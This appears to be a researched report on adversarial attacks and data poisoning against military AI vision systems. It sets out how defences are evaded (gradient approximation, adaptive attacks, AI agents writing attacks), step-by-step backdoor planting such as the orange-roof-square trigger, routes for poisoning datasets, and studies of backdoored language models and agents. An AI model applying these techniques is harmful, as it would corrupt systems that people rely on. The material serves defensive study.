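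Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, calculated that training against the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation per round, so a model that would normally take two days to train takes eighteen. Their best model also needed 300 million synthetic pictures, about 5,000 for every real one in CIFAR-10. An army with a handful of photographs of a new launcher can't easily do the same, since an image generator needs real pictures to learn from.

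*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The robust models came from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every entry with AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures a model still labels correctly after AutoAttack has tried to change its answer on each one. The table shows the most robust model for each set of pictures. The newest entries in RobustBench date from 2024.

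| Picture set | Largest change per pixel | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the same model | Clean accuracy of the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds) | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds, larger photographs) | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the robust model makes 6.4 errors per hundred, about 13 times as many as the best ordinary model, which makes 0.5. The comparison is a little unfair, because the best ordinary models often have newer designs. When Bunzel matched each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. The figures for robust models' accuracy under attack are also upper limits,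 since a better attack can only lower them. Talluri (2026), in *Auto-ART*, cites an attack that did more damage than AutoAttack to 16 of 20 defended models.

The 10,000-pixel model from the previous section helps to explain the lost accuracy. To resist such an attack, a model must ignore any clue faint enough for an attacker to reverse, even though that clue is real evidence in an unaltered picture. Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is inherent for a similar reason and would remain even with perfect training.

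Some researchers dispute that robustness has to reduce accuracy this much. *Robust Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that raised both clean and robust accuracy. Its baselines were other adversarially trained models, so the result suggests that existing methods lose more accuracy than necessary, but it doesn't show whether the gap with ordinary models can be fully closed. In robot learning, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022) found that the best adversarially trained models still performed well below the best ordinary ones, but that larger models lost less. It concluded that even larger models might close the gap.

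Scale alone seems unlikely to make models robust. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) found that the best accuracy under attack on the CIFAR-10 image benchmark rose from 44 to 71 percent over six years, and that extra computing improves results less in adversarial training than in ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74 percent in 2024, then fitted curves to their results that rise slowly and level off near 90 percent. Matching human performance with the methods of the time would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of that year's leading AI processors.

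The same team asked people to label the attacked pictures, and they got only about 90 percent right. In roughly a tenth of cases, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. A fair target for CIFAR-10 is therefore nearer 90 percent than 100, which makes the present shortfall about 15 points. The study was small, but its result agrees with the ceiling in the curves.

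For a military, a bigger problem is that the protection covers only the kind of change used in training. A model trained against faint changes to every pixel has not been trained on anything like a bright printed patch, whose pixels can take any value. Talluri summarises a test of 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the tester counted each model's worst result across the attacks, the models did worse than random guessing. A developer can also include patches in the inner maximisation, but must choose their sizes, shapes and positions in advance, and the enemy can choose others.

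### Why cleaning and screening kept failing

It would take fewer resources to leave the model unchanged and deal with altered pictures before they reach it. A cleaner g transforms each picture x before it reaches the model f, so the system's output becomes f(g(x)). JPEG compression is a simple example, because it discards fine detail of the kind that faint adversarial changes consist of. A screening model instead tries to recognise altered pictures and reject them.

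Defences like these often scored very well in early tests, partly because they stopped the attacker's search from finding the pictures that would fool the model, even though those pictures still existed. JPEG rounds numbers off, so nudging a pixel slightly usually leaves the result unchanged. The calculated gradient is then zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) named this effect "obfuscated gradients" and showed how to get round it.

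Their main trick relies on the fact that a cleaner has to leave ordinary pictures almost unchanged, or the model would stop recognising them. So g(x) is close to x. The attacker sends the picture through the cleaner and the model as usual to get the output, but when calculating the gradient pretends that the cleaner did nothing:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at the cleaned picture g(x)

This approximation is slightly wrong at every step, but the errors matter little over many steps. Some cleaners add random noise to the picture or resize it randomly, so the gradient points in a different direction each time. The attacker responds by averaging the gradient over many random draws, just as designers of printed patches average it over many camera angles.

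Athalye and colleagues attacked nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obscured gradients. They broke six of those completely and one partly, and cut the accuracy of four of them to zero when used alone. Adversarial training did not rely on obscured gradients, and the version they tested kept 47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, in line with its inventors' claims. They also listed signs that a defence only appears robust. For example, an attacker who may change the picture without limit should always succeed, so a defence that survives such an attack has only hindered the search for a change that fools the model.

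Researchers then began attacking their own defences before publishing them, but usually not hard enough. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented 13 published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks, which are built with knowledge of the defence. No single attack method worked on all 13. In the same year Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 defended models and in all but one case got lower accuracy than the designers had reported, often by more than 10 points, according to Talluri. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) noted in *AutoAdvExBench* that more than 30 peer-reviewed defences had been shown to be ineffective. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the most recent large re-evaluation, covered language models. Its attacks bypassed 12 defences, most of them more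 than 90 percent of the time, although the designers of most had reported attack success close to zero.

It is hard to build a model that resists adversarial attacks because the defender has to show that no attack will work, while an attacker has to find only one that does. If a designer spends a month trying to break a defence and fails, an attacker might still succeed with more time or a different method.

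**Cleaning with image generators.** The most serious attempt to make cleaning work uses diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. The defender adds enough noise to the suspect picture to cover the attacker's change, then has the diffusion model remove both the noise and the change. The best-known version, DiffPure, had a reported robust accuracy of 70.64 percent on CIFAR-10, close to the best adversarial training of its day. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), a later evaluation put the figure at 45.83 percent.

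*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why DiffPure was harder to test than JPEG. Simple filters like JPEG barely alter a clean picture, so testers can approximate the gradient well by assuming the filter does nothing. DiffPure's diffusion model changes even a clean picture noticeably, which makes this approximation poor, and calculating the true gradient through all its steps takes a lot of computing. The paper also found that cleaning seldom restores the original picture and more often smooths the attacker's change into something weaker.

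In 2025 Kassis and colleagues published DiffBreak, which calculates the gradients properly and also uses broad, smooth changes that the diffusion model treats as natural and so doesn't remove. *TARO* (2026) reports that two standard diffusion cleaners had 0.0 percent accuracy under this attack. TARO's own cleaner did substantially better. DiffBreak's smooth changes aren't held to the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel, so the 0.0 percent isn't comparable with the 75.28 percent in the table. The result is still useful to a military, because an enemy who alters real objects with paint isn't held to that limit either.

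*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defenses that need little computing power and try to clean adversarial changes out of images, in this case images of web-shop pages that AI agents had to read. With JPEG compression, the agents' accuracy was 40.0 percent when the attacker did not adapt to the defense and 8.3 percent when the attacker did. With added random noise, accuracy fell from 39.6 percent to 12.1 percent. The test used only 60 pages, so the margins of error are wide, but the results suggest that most of the protection came from the attacker not knowing about the defense. An army might reasonably use such a defense for that protection, at least until the enemy captures a drone that carries it and can study how it works.

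Screening has fared no better. *Learning to Verify* (2026) describes a screening model set to reject 5 percent of clean pictures by mistake, which at 30 frames a second would mean a false alarm about every two-thirds of a second. Attackers who targeted the model directly still got past it 53.8 percent of the time when it had been trained against adaptive attacks, and 99.8 percent of the time when it had not. Without that training, the attack made altered pictures look less suspicious to the model than clean ones. It ranked the altered picture as more suspicious in less than 1 percent of comparisons, while random guessing would do so in 50 percent.

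Adaptive attacks are also becoming easier to mount. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that they could not be automated, because each defence needs its own attack. Five years later, Carlini and colleagues gave AI agents the papers and code of real defences and asked them to write attacks. In the published results of *AutoAdvExBench*, the strongest combination of agents broke 37 percent of real-world defences and 87 percent of simplified ones written as exercises. Those agents ran on models from 2025 and earlier, so 37 percent is best read as a lower bound. An enemy with a new defence's code may soon be able to attack it without a specialist.

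### Guarantees, and how far they reach

A proof would end this contest, within its limits, because it covers every possible attack of a certain size. The best-known method is randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues established in 2019. The defender makes many copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and reports the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve of width σ in every pixel. Suppose the model gives label A on a share pA of noisy copies and its next most common label on a share pB. Then no change smaller than

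R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the reported label. R measures total change: square the change in every colour value, add up the squares and take the square root. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28.

The proof relies on the fact that noisy copies of the altered picture overlap heavily with noisy copies of the original when the change is small compared with the noise. A change of total size r can lower A's share to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ) and raise the runner-up's share to no more than Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). The label stays the same as long as the first bound is above the second, so setting them equal and solving for r gives the formula.

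With σ = 0.25, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.125 × 2.56, or about 0.32. An attacker who prints a patch of 25 by 25 pixels controls 625 pixels with three colour values each. If each value can move across the whole range from 0 to 1, the total change can reach √1,875, or about 43, which is some 135 times the radius the guarantee covers. Even faint changes can exceed the radius because they add up over so many pixels. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, moving every colour value by 2/255 produces a total change of about 3.0, more than nine times the radius, though a person would not see the difference.

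More noise widens the radius but also hides the target from the model. A patch that size would require noise with σ of about 34, when the full range from black to white is 1. Using more noisy copies helps only up to a point. At σ = 0.25, even if the model gave 100,000 copies the same label, the defender could be 99.9 percent confident of a radius of only about 0.95. At a millisecond each, 100,000 runs take 100 seconds for one picture.

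Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* that smoothing's certified radii are usually smaller than changes a person can't see, and that no existing defence combines large scale, guarantees and practical robustness. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the Shadow Attack, which targets certified systems directly with changes that are large in total but look natural. The guarantee still holds, because the changes lie outside the certified radius, but a user who trusts any picture that comes with a certificate can be fooled. Software that checks other kinds of guarantee can also be faulty, and Talluri cites a test that found bugs in three established checking programs.

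Defending against patches requires a different kind of proof, one that assumes the attacker can alter only a limited area but can change it by any amount. PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2022, provides such a proof by covering parts of the picture. The defender chooses a set of masks so that at least one will completely hide a patch of a given size, wherever it lands. The model then labels the picture once under each mask. If all the labels agree, the defender accepts that label, because at least one came from a picture with no visible patch.

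If the answers disagree, the defender takes each masked picture that gave a minority answer and adds each mask in turn. When the first mask already hides the patch, the second-round answers all agree, and the defender accepts that label. When the first mask missed the patch, one of the second masks will hide it and break the agreement. If none of the minority answers passes this test, the defender uses the majority answer. The guarantee holds for any picture that the model labels correctly under every pair of masks.

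On ImageNet, this method kept clean accuracy at 83.9 percent, close to that of an undefended model, and certified 62.1 percent of pictures against a square patch covering 2 percent of the picture at any position. The 25-by-25 patch that was far too large for smoothing falls within that limit, since it covers only 1.2 percent of a 224-by-224 picture. However, the method requires much more computing. With 36 masks, the model has to run 36 times on a picture that causes no disagreement, and many more times on one that does. The method also makes the strong assumption that the defender knows in advance how large the patch can be and how many there are.

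Those assumptions are harder to meet in aerial images. A patch on a car roof may take up a tiny part of the image but cover most of the car, so a mask big enough to hide the patch also hides the car. The proof holds only if the model can recognise a partly covered object, and a vehicle that fills only a few dozen pixels shows too little detail to be recognised once part of it is covered.

### DARPA's attempt at general defences

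The US government's largest public effort was Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, or GARD. When the programme began, most defences worked against one attack but failed against the next. DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes a plan to develop defences against broad classes of attack, based on theory, and to build a testbed that could measure them in realistic scenarios. The programme would begin with images and move on to video, audio and systems with several sensors. Hava Siegelmann, then its manager, compared the intended defences to an immune system, which fights off an infection and remembers it.

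The testing side produced the most visible results. DARPA (2021) released a package of free tools that December:

- Armory, a virtual platform from the company Two Six Technologies and others, runs a defence against known attacks in set scenarios, so that different teams can repeat one another's tests.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that predates GARD and that IBM helps to develop, supplies Armory with many of its attacks. It covers poisoning and the theft of models as well as evasion.
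- APRICOT, a dataset for object detectors, lets researchers test defences against physical patches.
- A self-study course from Google contains deliberately broken defences on which researchers can practise finding faults.

The course later supplied the 24 exercise defences in Carlini and colleagues' benchmark. AI agents broke these more easily than the benchmark's other defences.

There is less evidence about how well the defences work. DARPA's *GARD* summary lists tools and datasets but gives no figure for how much any defence improved a military system. In March 2024 Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, said the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against noise and physical patches, and that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office had received some of the tools. He said the office could adapt them to military needs, but named no system that would use them. DefenseScoop's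 *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, which reported his remarks, adds that the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending.

Industry was to take over the public tools. Bruce Draper, Siegelmann's successor, said in an interview for the Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems* that after 2024 IBM would continue work on the toolbox and Two Six would continue work on Armory. He hoped that volunteers and companies would form a community around them. By then the Linux Foundation's AI arm had recognised the toolbox as a mature project, and in 2026 Talluri still listed it among the standard frameworks. The toolbox's survival as a research tool is much better documented than any use in a fielded weapon.

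A year before GARD ended, its manager, Draper, said that developers always give up a little accuracy for robustness and that no single defence will be perfect forever. Draper also acknowledged that practice had advanced further than theory, even though a theoretical foundation was one of the programme's three original objectives.

### What makes it harder for a military

Most of the numbers above come from tests on small photographs, run on large computers. The leading CIFAR-10 models in RobustBench belong to a family whose members can have more than 250 million parameters, and they classify images of 32 by 32 pixels. A high-definition video frame has about 2,000 times as many pixels, and a small drone has to process it on a chip that draws power from the same battery as the motors.

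Shrinking a model to fit on a drone probably makes it easier to fool. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that a tenfold increase in model size cut attack success by 13.4 percent on average, while a tenfold increase in training data cut it by only 3.2 percent. Nobody ran that comparison on drone hardware, so applying it to onboard models is an inference. However, Bartoldson and colleagues beat an earlier robustness record by a point with a model a third of the size and the same training budget, so some of the lost robustness can be recovered.

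Time is just as tight. At 30 frames a second, a detector has 33 milliseconds per frame. If one run of the model takes a millisecond, a patch defence that uses 36 masks needs 36 milliseconds, which is already too long. Smoothing with even 1,000 noisy copies takes a second, during which a truck at 50 kilometres an hour moves 14 metres. There is much more time when satellite pictures are processed on a ground server. A commander could also use the slow defences only on the few detections that might lead to a strike, but this would not help find a launcher that the fast model missed.

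Using several sensors makes a model harder to defend because adversarial training and certificates both need a precise statement of what the attacker may do. A limit such as "no pixel changes by more than 8/255" describes changes to a camera image. It does not cover a corner reflector that fools radar or a cold patch that fools an infrared sensor. The developer has to describe the possible attacks on each sensor, then on combinations of them. Training against joint attacks adds more computation to a process that already takes nine times as much as normal training.

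Distribution shift also undermines the results. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker can always choose to change nothing. If a detector trained on summer pictures finds only 60 percent of vehicles in snow, adversarial training on the summer pictures can't guarantee more than 60 percent there. A certificate doesn't help, because it guarantees only that the answer won't change, not that it is right. A smoothed model may mistake a snow-covered launcher for a shed and still have a valid certificate for that answer. RAND's shuffled-pixel defence gave up accuracy to blunt attacks, and its accuracy would have been even lower in unfamiliar terrain.

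Because no defence is permanent, Draper proposed that everyone using the shared toolbox download each better defence as soon as somebody invents it. A company can update a spam filter this way, but someone has to test a retrained target recogniser again before a commander can rely on it. Enemy crews who repaint their trucks to fool the recogniser need only their own commander's approval. If approval of the retrained model takes months, the model in the field will usually be defending against outdated attacks.

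## How is training data poisoned, and how much of it must an attacker control?

The usual response to a new disguise is to retrain the model, but that requires fresh data, and an enemy may have tampered with some of it. Experimental results differ widely on how much of the data the enemy must control. In one experiment, 250 planted documents put a backdoor into a language model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). In another, researchers poisoned 30 percent of a set of military vehicle pictures, and the attack still failed most of the time. These results conflict less than they seem to, because 30 percent of that set was at most 437 pictures.

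### Wrong labels, altered pictures and backdoors

The simplest method is label flipping, in which the attacker changes the labels but not the images. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, gives the example of drone images in which enemy vehicles are labeled "civilian truck". A model trained on these images under-reports threats. Anyone who compares an image with its label can spot the error.

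Clean-label poisoning avoids this weakness. The labels stay correct, and the attacker makes slight changes to the pictures. It works because a network first turns each picture into a list of numbers, called features, and then chooses a label from those features. Suppose the attacker wants the model to read one particular picture of a tank, t, as a truck. Shafahi and colleagues published a method for this in 2018. The attacker starts from an ordinary photograph of a truck, b, and searches for the picture x that minimises

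‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f gives a picture's features. The first term pulls the features of x toward those of the tank, the second keeps x looking like the truck, and β sets the balance between them. A careful labeller will correctly label x as a truck. The model then learns to associate features like the tank's with the label "truck", and so misclassifies t. To calculate the features, the attacker needs a copy of the network or something close to it, which is often easy to get because many developers start from the same public models.

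A backdoor makes a model misbehave when its input contains a trigger. In a 2017 example that Smith and Ingram reprint, Gu and colleagues trained a model that classified stop signs as speed limit signs whenever they had a yellow square on them. Most backdoors combine altered pictures with wrong labels, but Smith and Ingram cite later work that planted a trigger by changing only the labels.

Object detectors give the attacker more options than image classifiers do, because a detector has to find objects as well as name them. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) describes four attacks, in which a trigger makes the detector report an object that isn't there, misname one object, misname every object in the picture, or miss an object. An army could use the first to create decoys and the last to hide a launcher.

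### One backdoor, from planted picture to painted roof

In the earlier example, a detector misses armoured vehicles that have an orange square on the roof. To plant that backdoor, an army collects a few hundred overhead pictures of armoured vehicles, pastes an orange square onto each roof, and deletes the box around each vehicle from the label file, so that the pictures are labelled as empty ground. The army then gets the pictures and labels into a dataset that the enemy's developers use.

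Early in training, the model detects the vehicles in the planted pictures because they look like all the others. The training program counts each detection as a false alarm and adjusts the parameters to lower the model's confidence. Ordinary pictures of the same vehicles, with their boxes intact, raise it again. The only consistent difference between the two groups is the orange square, so the model can fit both by using the square as strong evidence against a vehicle. As a simplified example, suppose the hull, tracks and turret add 3 points, the square subtracts 6, and the model reports a vehicle whenever the total is above zero. A vehicle then scores 3 without the square and −3 with it.

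The developers test the finished model on pictures held back from training. None of these has an orange square, so the model does as well as a clean one. Hershkovitz warns that a poisoned model can receive full operational certification this way. Months later, crews paint orange squares on their roofs and the drones stop reporting them.

Planting pictures of the square in the training data is easier in some ways than designing an adversarial patch. The attacker doesn't need the finished model to calculate a pattern, because the attacker chose the pattern beforehand and the developers trained the model on it. The planted pictures can also show the square in shade, at an angle and at several sizes. But the square still has to cover enough pixels for the camera to resolve it, which was the problem with the patches on RAND's Jeep. The attack also works only against models trained on the planted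 pictures.

### Routes into a military model

Hershkovitz's four main cases of poisoning are all civilian: a Microsoft chatbot, the manipulation of Wikipedia and of a large image dataset, a Russian-linked propaganda network, and a research test on drug-dosing data. They are good evidence that some poisoning routes exist, but for other routes a military has only arguments.

The evidence is strongest for poisoning through public datasets. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. If the owner of a listed site lets its domain expire, an attacker can buy the domain and put different pictures at the same addresses. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost of poisoning 0.01 percent (about 40,000 pictures) of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images, at roughly $60. Text datasets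 have a similar weakness. Wikipedia periodically publishes copies of its articles, and an attacker who edits a page just before it is copied can get false text into the copy even if an editor corrects the live page soon afterward. Hershkovitz reports that well-timed edits could reach 6 to 7 percent of the text in a copy.

Posting material online doesn't guarantee that anyone will train on it, because developers filter what they collect. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 0.13 percent of the comments an attacker planted on web pages would end up in a training set. At that rate, the attacker would need to post on about 190,000 pages (250 / 0.0013) to place 250 documents. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million pages, which they consider within reach of automated commenting software.

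**Pretrained models.** A developer who fine-tunes somebody else's model inherits whatever is in it. Attackers have uploaded models under names almost identical to trusted ones. Hershkovitz describes one such incident, PoisonGPT, in which a doctored language model appeared normal. Smith and Ingram report that researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, in early 2024 and were still finding them a year later. Those files contained ordinary malware that ran when someone loaded the model. They are evidence that developers can pick up hostile files from a public site, but not that anyone has planted a backdoor in a model's learned behaviour this way.

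Smith and Ingram also describe laboratory attacks in which compressing the model triggers the malicious behavior. Engineers often store a model's parameters with fewer digits so that it fits on a small device, and an attacker can design a model that behaves normally until it is compressed this way. A drone program that tested only the full-size version would miss the fault.

Contractors who label training images can flip labels without breaking into any system. Hershkovitz cites a study of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, in which 25 to 35 percent of responses looked suspicious or unreliable. He infers that hostile labellers working together could change a model's behaviour if they made up 3 to 5 percent of the workforce. The study measured carelessness and insincerity, so it is evidence that bad answers get through, but it did not test deliberate sabotage.

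**Scenes staged for enemy cameras.** An army can also stage what an enemy drone sees and wait for the other side to train on the footage. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Dutch research institute TNO, suggests that an opponent might attach patches to buildings or vehicles it expects the other side to record. The study added all its patches digitally, so it did not test this. Real objects can work as triggers once a backdoor is in place. In *CIS-BA* (2025) the trigger was a person holding an umbrella overhead, and *DETOUR* (2026) cites an earlier physical attack that made a detector miss objects or report false ones. But in these attacks someone still had to put the poisoned examples into the training set.

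Staging has a limit that the other routes don't, because the attacker controls the scene but not the label. If an army parks its launchers under distinctive netting, for example, the enemy's analysts will still label them correctly, so the model learns only to associate the netting with launchers. The army benefits only if it later moves the launchers into the open or stretches netting over empty ground.

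**Field data used for retraining.** The best-known demonstration is Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot whose behaviour users quickly changed in 2016 by feeding it hostile conversation. For military systems, the risk is theoretical. Schuyler Moore's proposal for quick retraining by troops would add to it, because data planted by the enemy could also reach the model sooner. The danger is greater if the old model labels the new pictures. If it missed a truck disguised with stripes, the picture would enter the next training set labelled as an empty road. The disguise would then have produced a flipped label without any further effort by the enemy.

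In federated learning, many devices train their own copies of a model and send only the parameter changes to a central server. Hershkovitz notes that a hostile participant can send corrupted changes, and that the server never receives the data used to produce them. A captured vehicle or radio could become such a participant.

### The Dutch test on military vehicles

Liezenga and colleagues tested whether a published backdoor would work on a military detector. They collected 1,456 public images containing 2,438 labelled civilian cars, military trucks and military tanks. They took pretrained versions of YOLOv3 and YOLOv10, two members of a widely used family of fast detectors, and trained them on these images for 30 rounds.

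They used the BadDet attack that misnames every object in a picture. To poison a training image, they placed a small colourful square in its top-left corner and changed the labels to "military truck". The square was slightly transparent, to imitate real lighting and make it less obvious:

new pixel = 0.2 × original pixel + 0.8 × patch pixel

They tried nine patch sizes, from 10 by 10 to 50 by 50 pixels, and measured each model's F1 score on clean test images and its attack success rate on test images that all had the patch.

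| Detector | Share of training images poisoned | Attack success across patch sizes | F1 on clean images, at the most successful size |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | None | n/a | 94.2% |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 17.3–28.9% | 80.1% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 35.0–52.2% | 71.5% |
| YOLOv10 | None | n/a | 94.9% |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 5.2–10.0% | 87.9% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 17.3–39.4% | 79.9% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 37.1–49.5% | 69.1% |

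The highest success rate, 52.2 percent, came with a drop of almost 23 points in the F1 score on clean images, which a developer would probably notice and investigate. The attack also did worse than in its original tests. With 30 percent of the data poisoned, Chan and colleagues had reached success rates of 48.5 percent against YOLOv3 on COCO, a large public set of everyday scenes, and 75.7 percent on VOC2007, a smaller set.

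Liezenga and colleagues doubt that even these successes were mostly due to the patch. The models also labeled objects in clean images as military trucks, at a rate similar to or higher than the attack success rate. Patch size made no consistent difference either, although a model that relied on the patch should presumably detect a large one more easily. When the team cut the poisoned share to 20 percent, the attack success rate fell to 10 percent or less.

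Wrong labels alone could explain much of this. Even a model that does not respond to the patch is trained on a set in which three images in ten have false labels, so it learns to label some tanks as trucks. When it makes that mistake on a patched image, the mistake counts as a success for the attacker. The figures for YOLOv10 fit this explanation: at both 20 and 30 percent, the patch size with the highest attack success also had the lowest F1 score on clean images. A useful control would be a model trained on the same wrong labels without any patches. Its error rate would show how much of the attack's success came from the labels alone.

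The dataset also limits how far the test's results apply to a drone's detector, because it is small, most of its pictures were taken from the ground, and the vehicles are large in the frame.

Other backdoors in object detectors have done far better, so 30 percent isn't a minimum. *BadDet+* (2026) reports an improved attack that made objects disappear 97 to 98 percent of the time on three detectors tested with COCO. It reduced mean average precision on clean images by about one point for two of them and six for the third. Align, an older attack in the same comparison, succeeded only 32 to 38 percent of the time, so the attacker's method makes a large difference. In *CIS-BA*, the success rate of the umbrella attack on YOLOv3 levelled off once the poisoned share passed 0.9 percent, with no loss of normal performance. The required share can be lower still when some kinds of object are much rarer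 than others, as enemy launchers are likely to be. In preliminary tests on extremely unbalanced data, *RPP* (2026) found that an attack could succeed more than 95 percent of the time with 0.3 percent of the data poisoned.

### The 250-document study

Language models train on so much text that an attacker would have to plant an enormous amount to control even a small percentage of it. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic tested whether an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training data (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They normally used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much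 clean text as the smallest.

The researchers planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the training text. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The researchers also trained versions of two of the models on half and double the usual amount of text, and they trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

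To measure gibberish, they used perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σ ln pᵢ )

T is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the i-th token. If every token has a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. The team compared what each model wrote after 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and treated a rise in perplexity of more than 50 as a successful attack.

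The attack worked on models of every size tested when 250 documents were poisoned, raising perplexity by more than 200, but it worked on none of them with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's. The effect was nearly the same across model sizes, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest.

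The same pattern appeared when the team fine-tuned finished models. They taught Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. They fitted this curve to the results:

success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the total number of examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. On this curve, an attacker needs about 17 poisoned examples for a 50 percent success rate if the dataset has 1,000 examples, and about 20 if it has 100,000. The team warns that other curves would fit about as well, so these figures are rough.

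Souly and colleagues did not show that such a backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant, and their small tests suggest that it might not. Those tests used a different backdoor, which made models switch from English to German. Between 50 and 100 corrective examples greatly weakened it in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and similar training almost eliminated it in Pythia, an open model. Souly and colleagues also did not establish whether the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant above 13 billion parameters, or whether harmful actions need more examples than gibberish does. Anthropic argues in its account of the work that an attacker's main difficulty is getting material into the training set, which fits the 0.13 percent that Graf and colleagues estimated for web comments.

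Later work has answered some of these questions. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on text that was 0.1 percent poisoned, then turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor survived this later training, all of which was clean, and the largest model was the most vulnerable. But 0.1 percent amounted to about 500,000 poisoned documents, far more than 250. When the team cut the number to 2,500, the agent took the harmful action on only 1.4 percent of the prompts containing the trigger, even with 32 attempts at each prompt. That figure comes from a single training run.

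The figure of 250 therefore applies only to a simple behaviour that the researchers measured before any later training. Hu and colleagues always used the same amount of text, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the text.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the data. They tried to plant a hidden action, set off by a trigger, in a 4-billion-parameter agent. Across 161 fine-tuning runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples independently. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a backdoor, even when those made up almost half the data. From about 1,000 poisoned examples, backdoors became common regardless of the share. Chance played a large part near the threshold, where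 four runs with the same data ended with success rates between 23 and 99.7 percent.

### When the count matters and when the share does

A simple model helps to explain these results. Suppose a program adds up the weights of the features in a picture and labels it "truck" if the total is above zero. A tank's normal appearance has a weight of −10, and a patch the program has never seen has a weight of 0. The goal of training is for each picture to score at least 10 points on the correct side of zero. When a picture falls short, the program moves the weight of every feature in it by one point towards the side that matches its label.

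The attacker now adds a picture of a patched tank with the label "truck". Both weights rise by one, to −9 for the tank's appearance and 1 for the patch. The next clean picture of a tank lowers the appearance weight back to −10, but leaves the patch weight at 1 because the picture contains no patch. After 11 poisoned pictures, the patch weight is 11 and a patched tank scores 1, so the model classifies it as a truck. The attacker would need the same 11 pictures whether the developer had a thousand clean ones or a million.

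If the attacker flips labels without adding a patch, each wrong label raises the weight of the tank's appearance by one point, and the next correctly labelled tank lowers it again. The program starts calling tanks trucks only if wrong labels arrive faster than correct ones can undo them, so the result depends on the share of labels that are wrong. An everyday trigger, such as common camouflage netting, would fall between the cases with and without a patch, because clean pictures containing netting would partly undo the effect of the poisoned ones.

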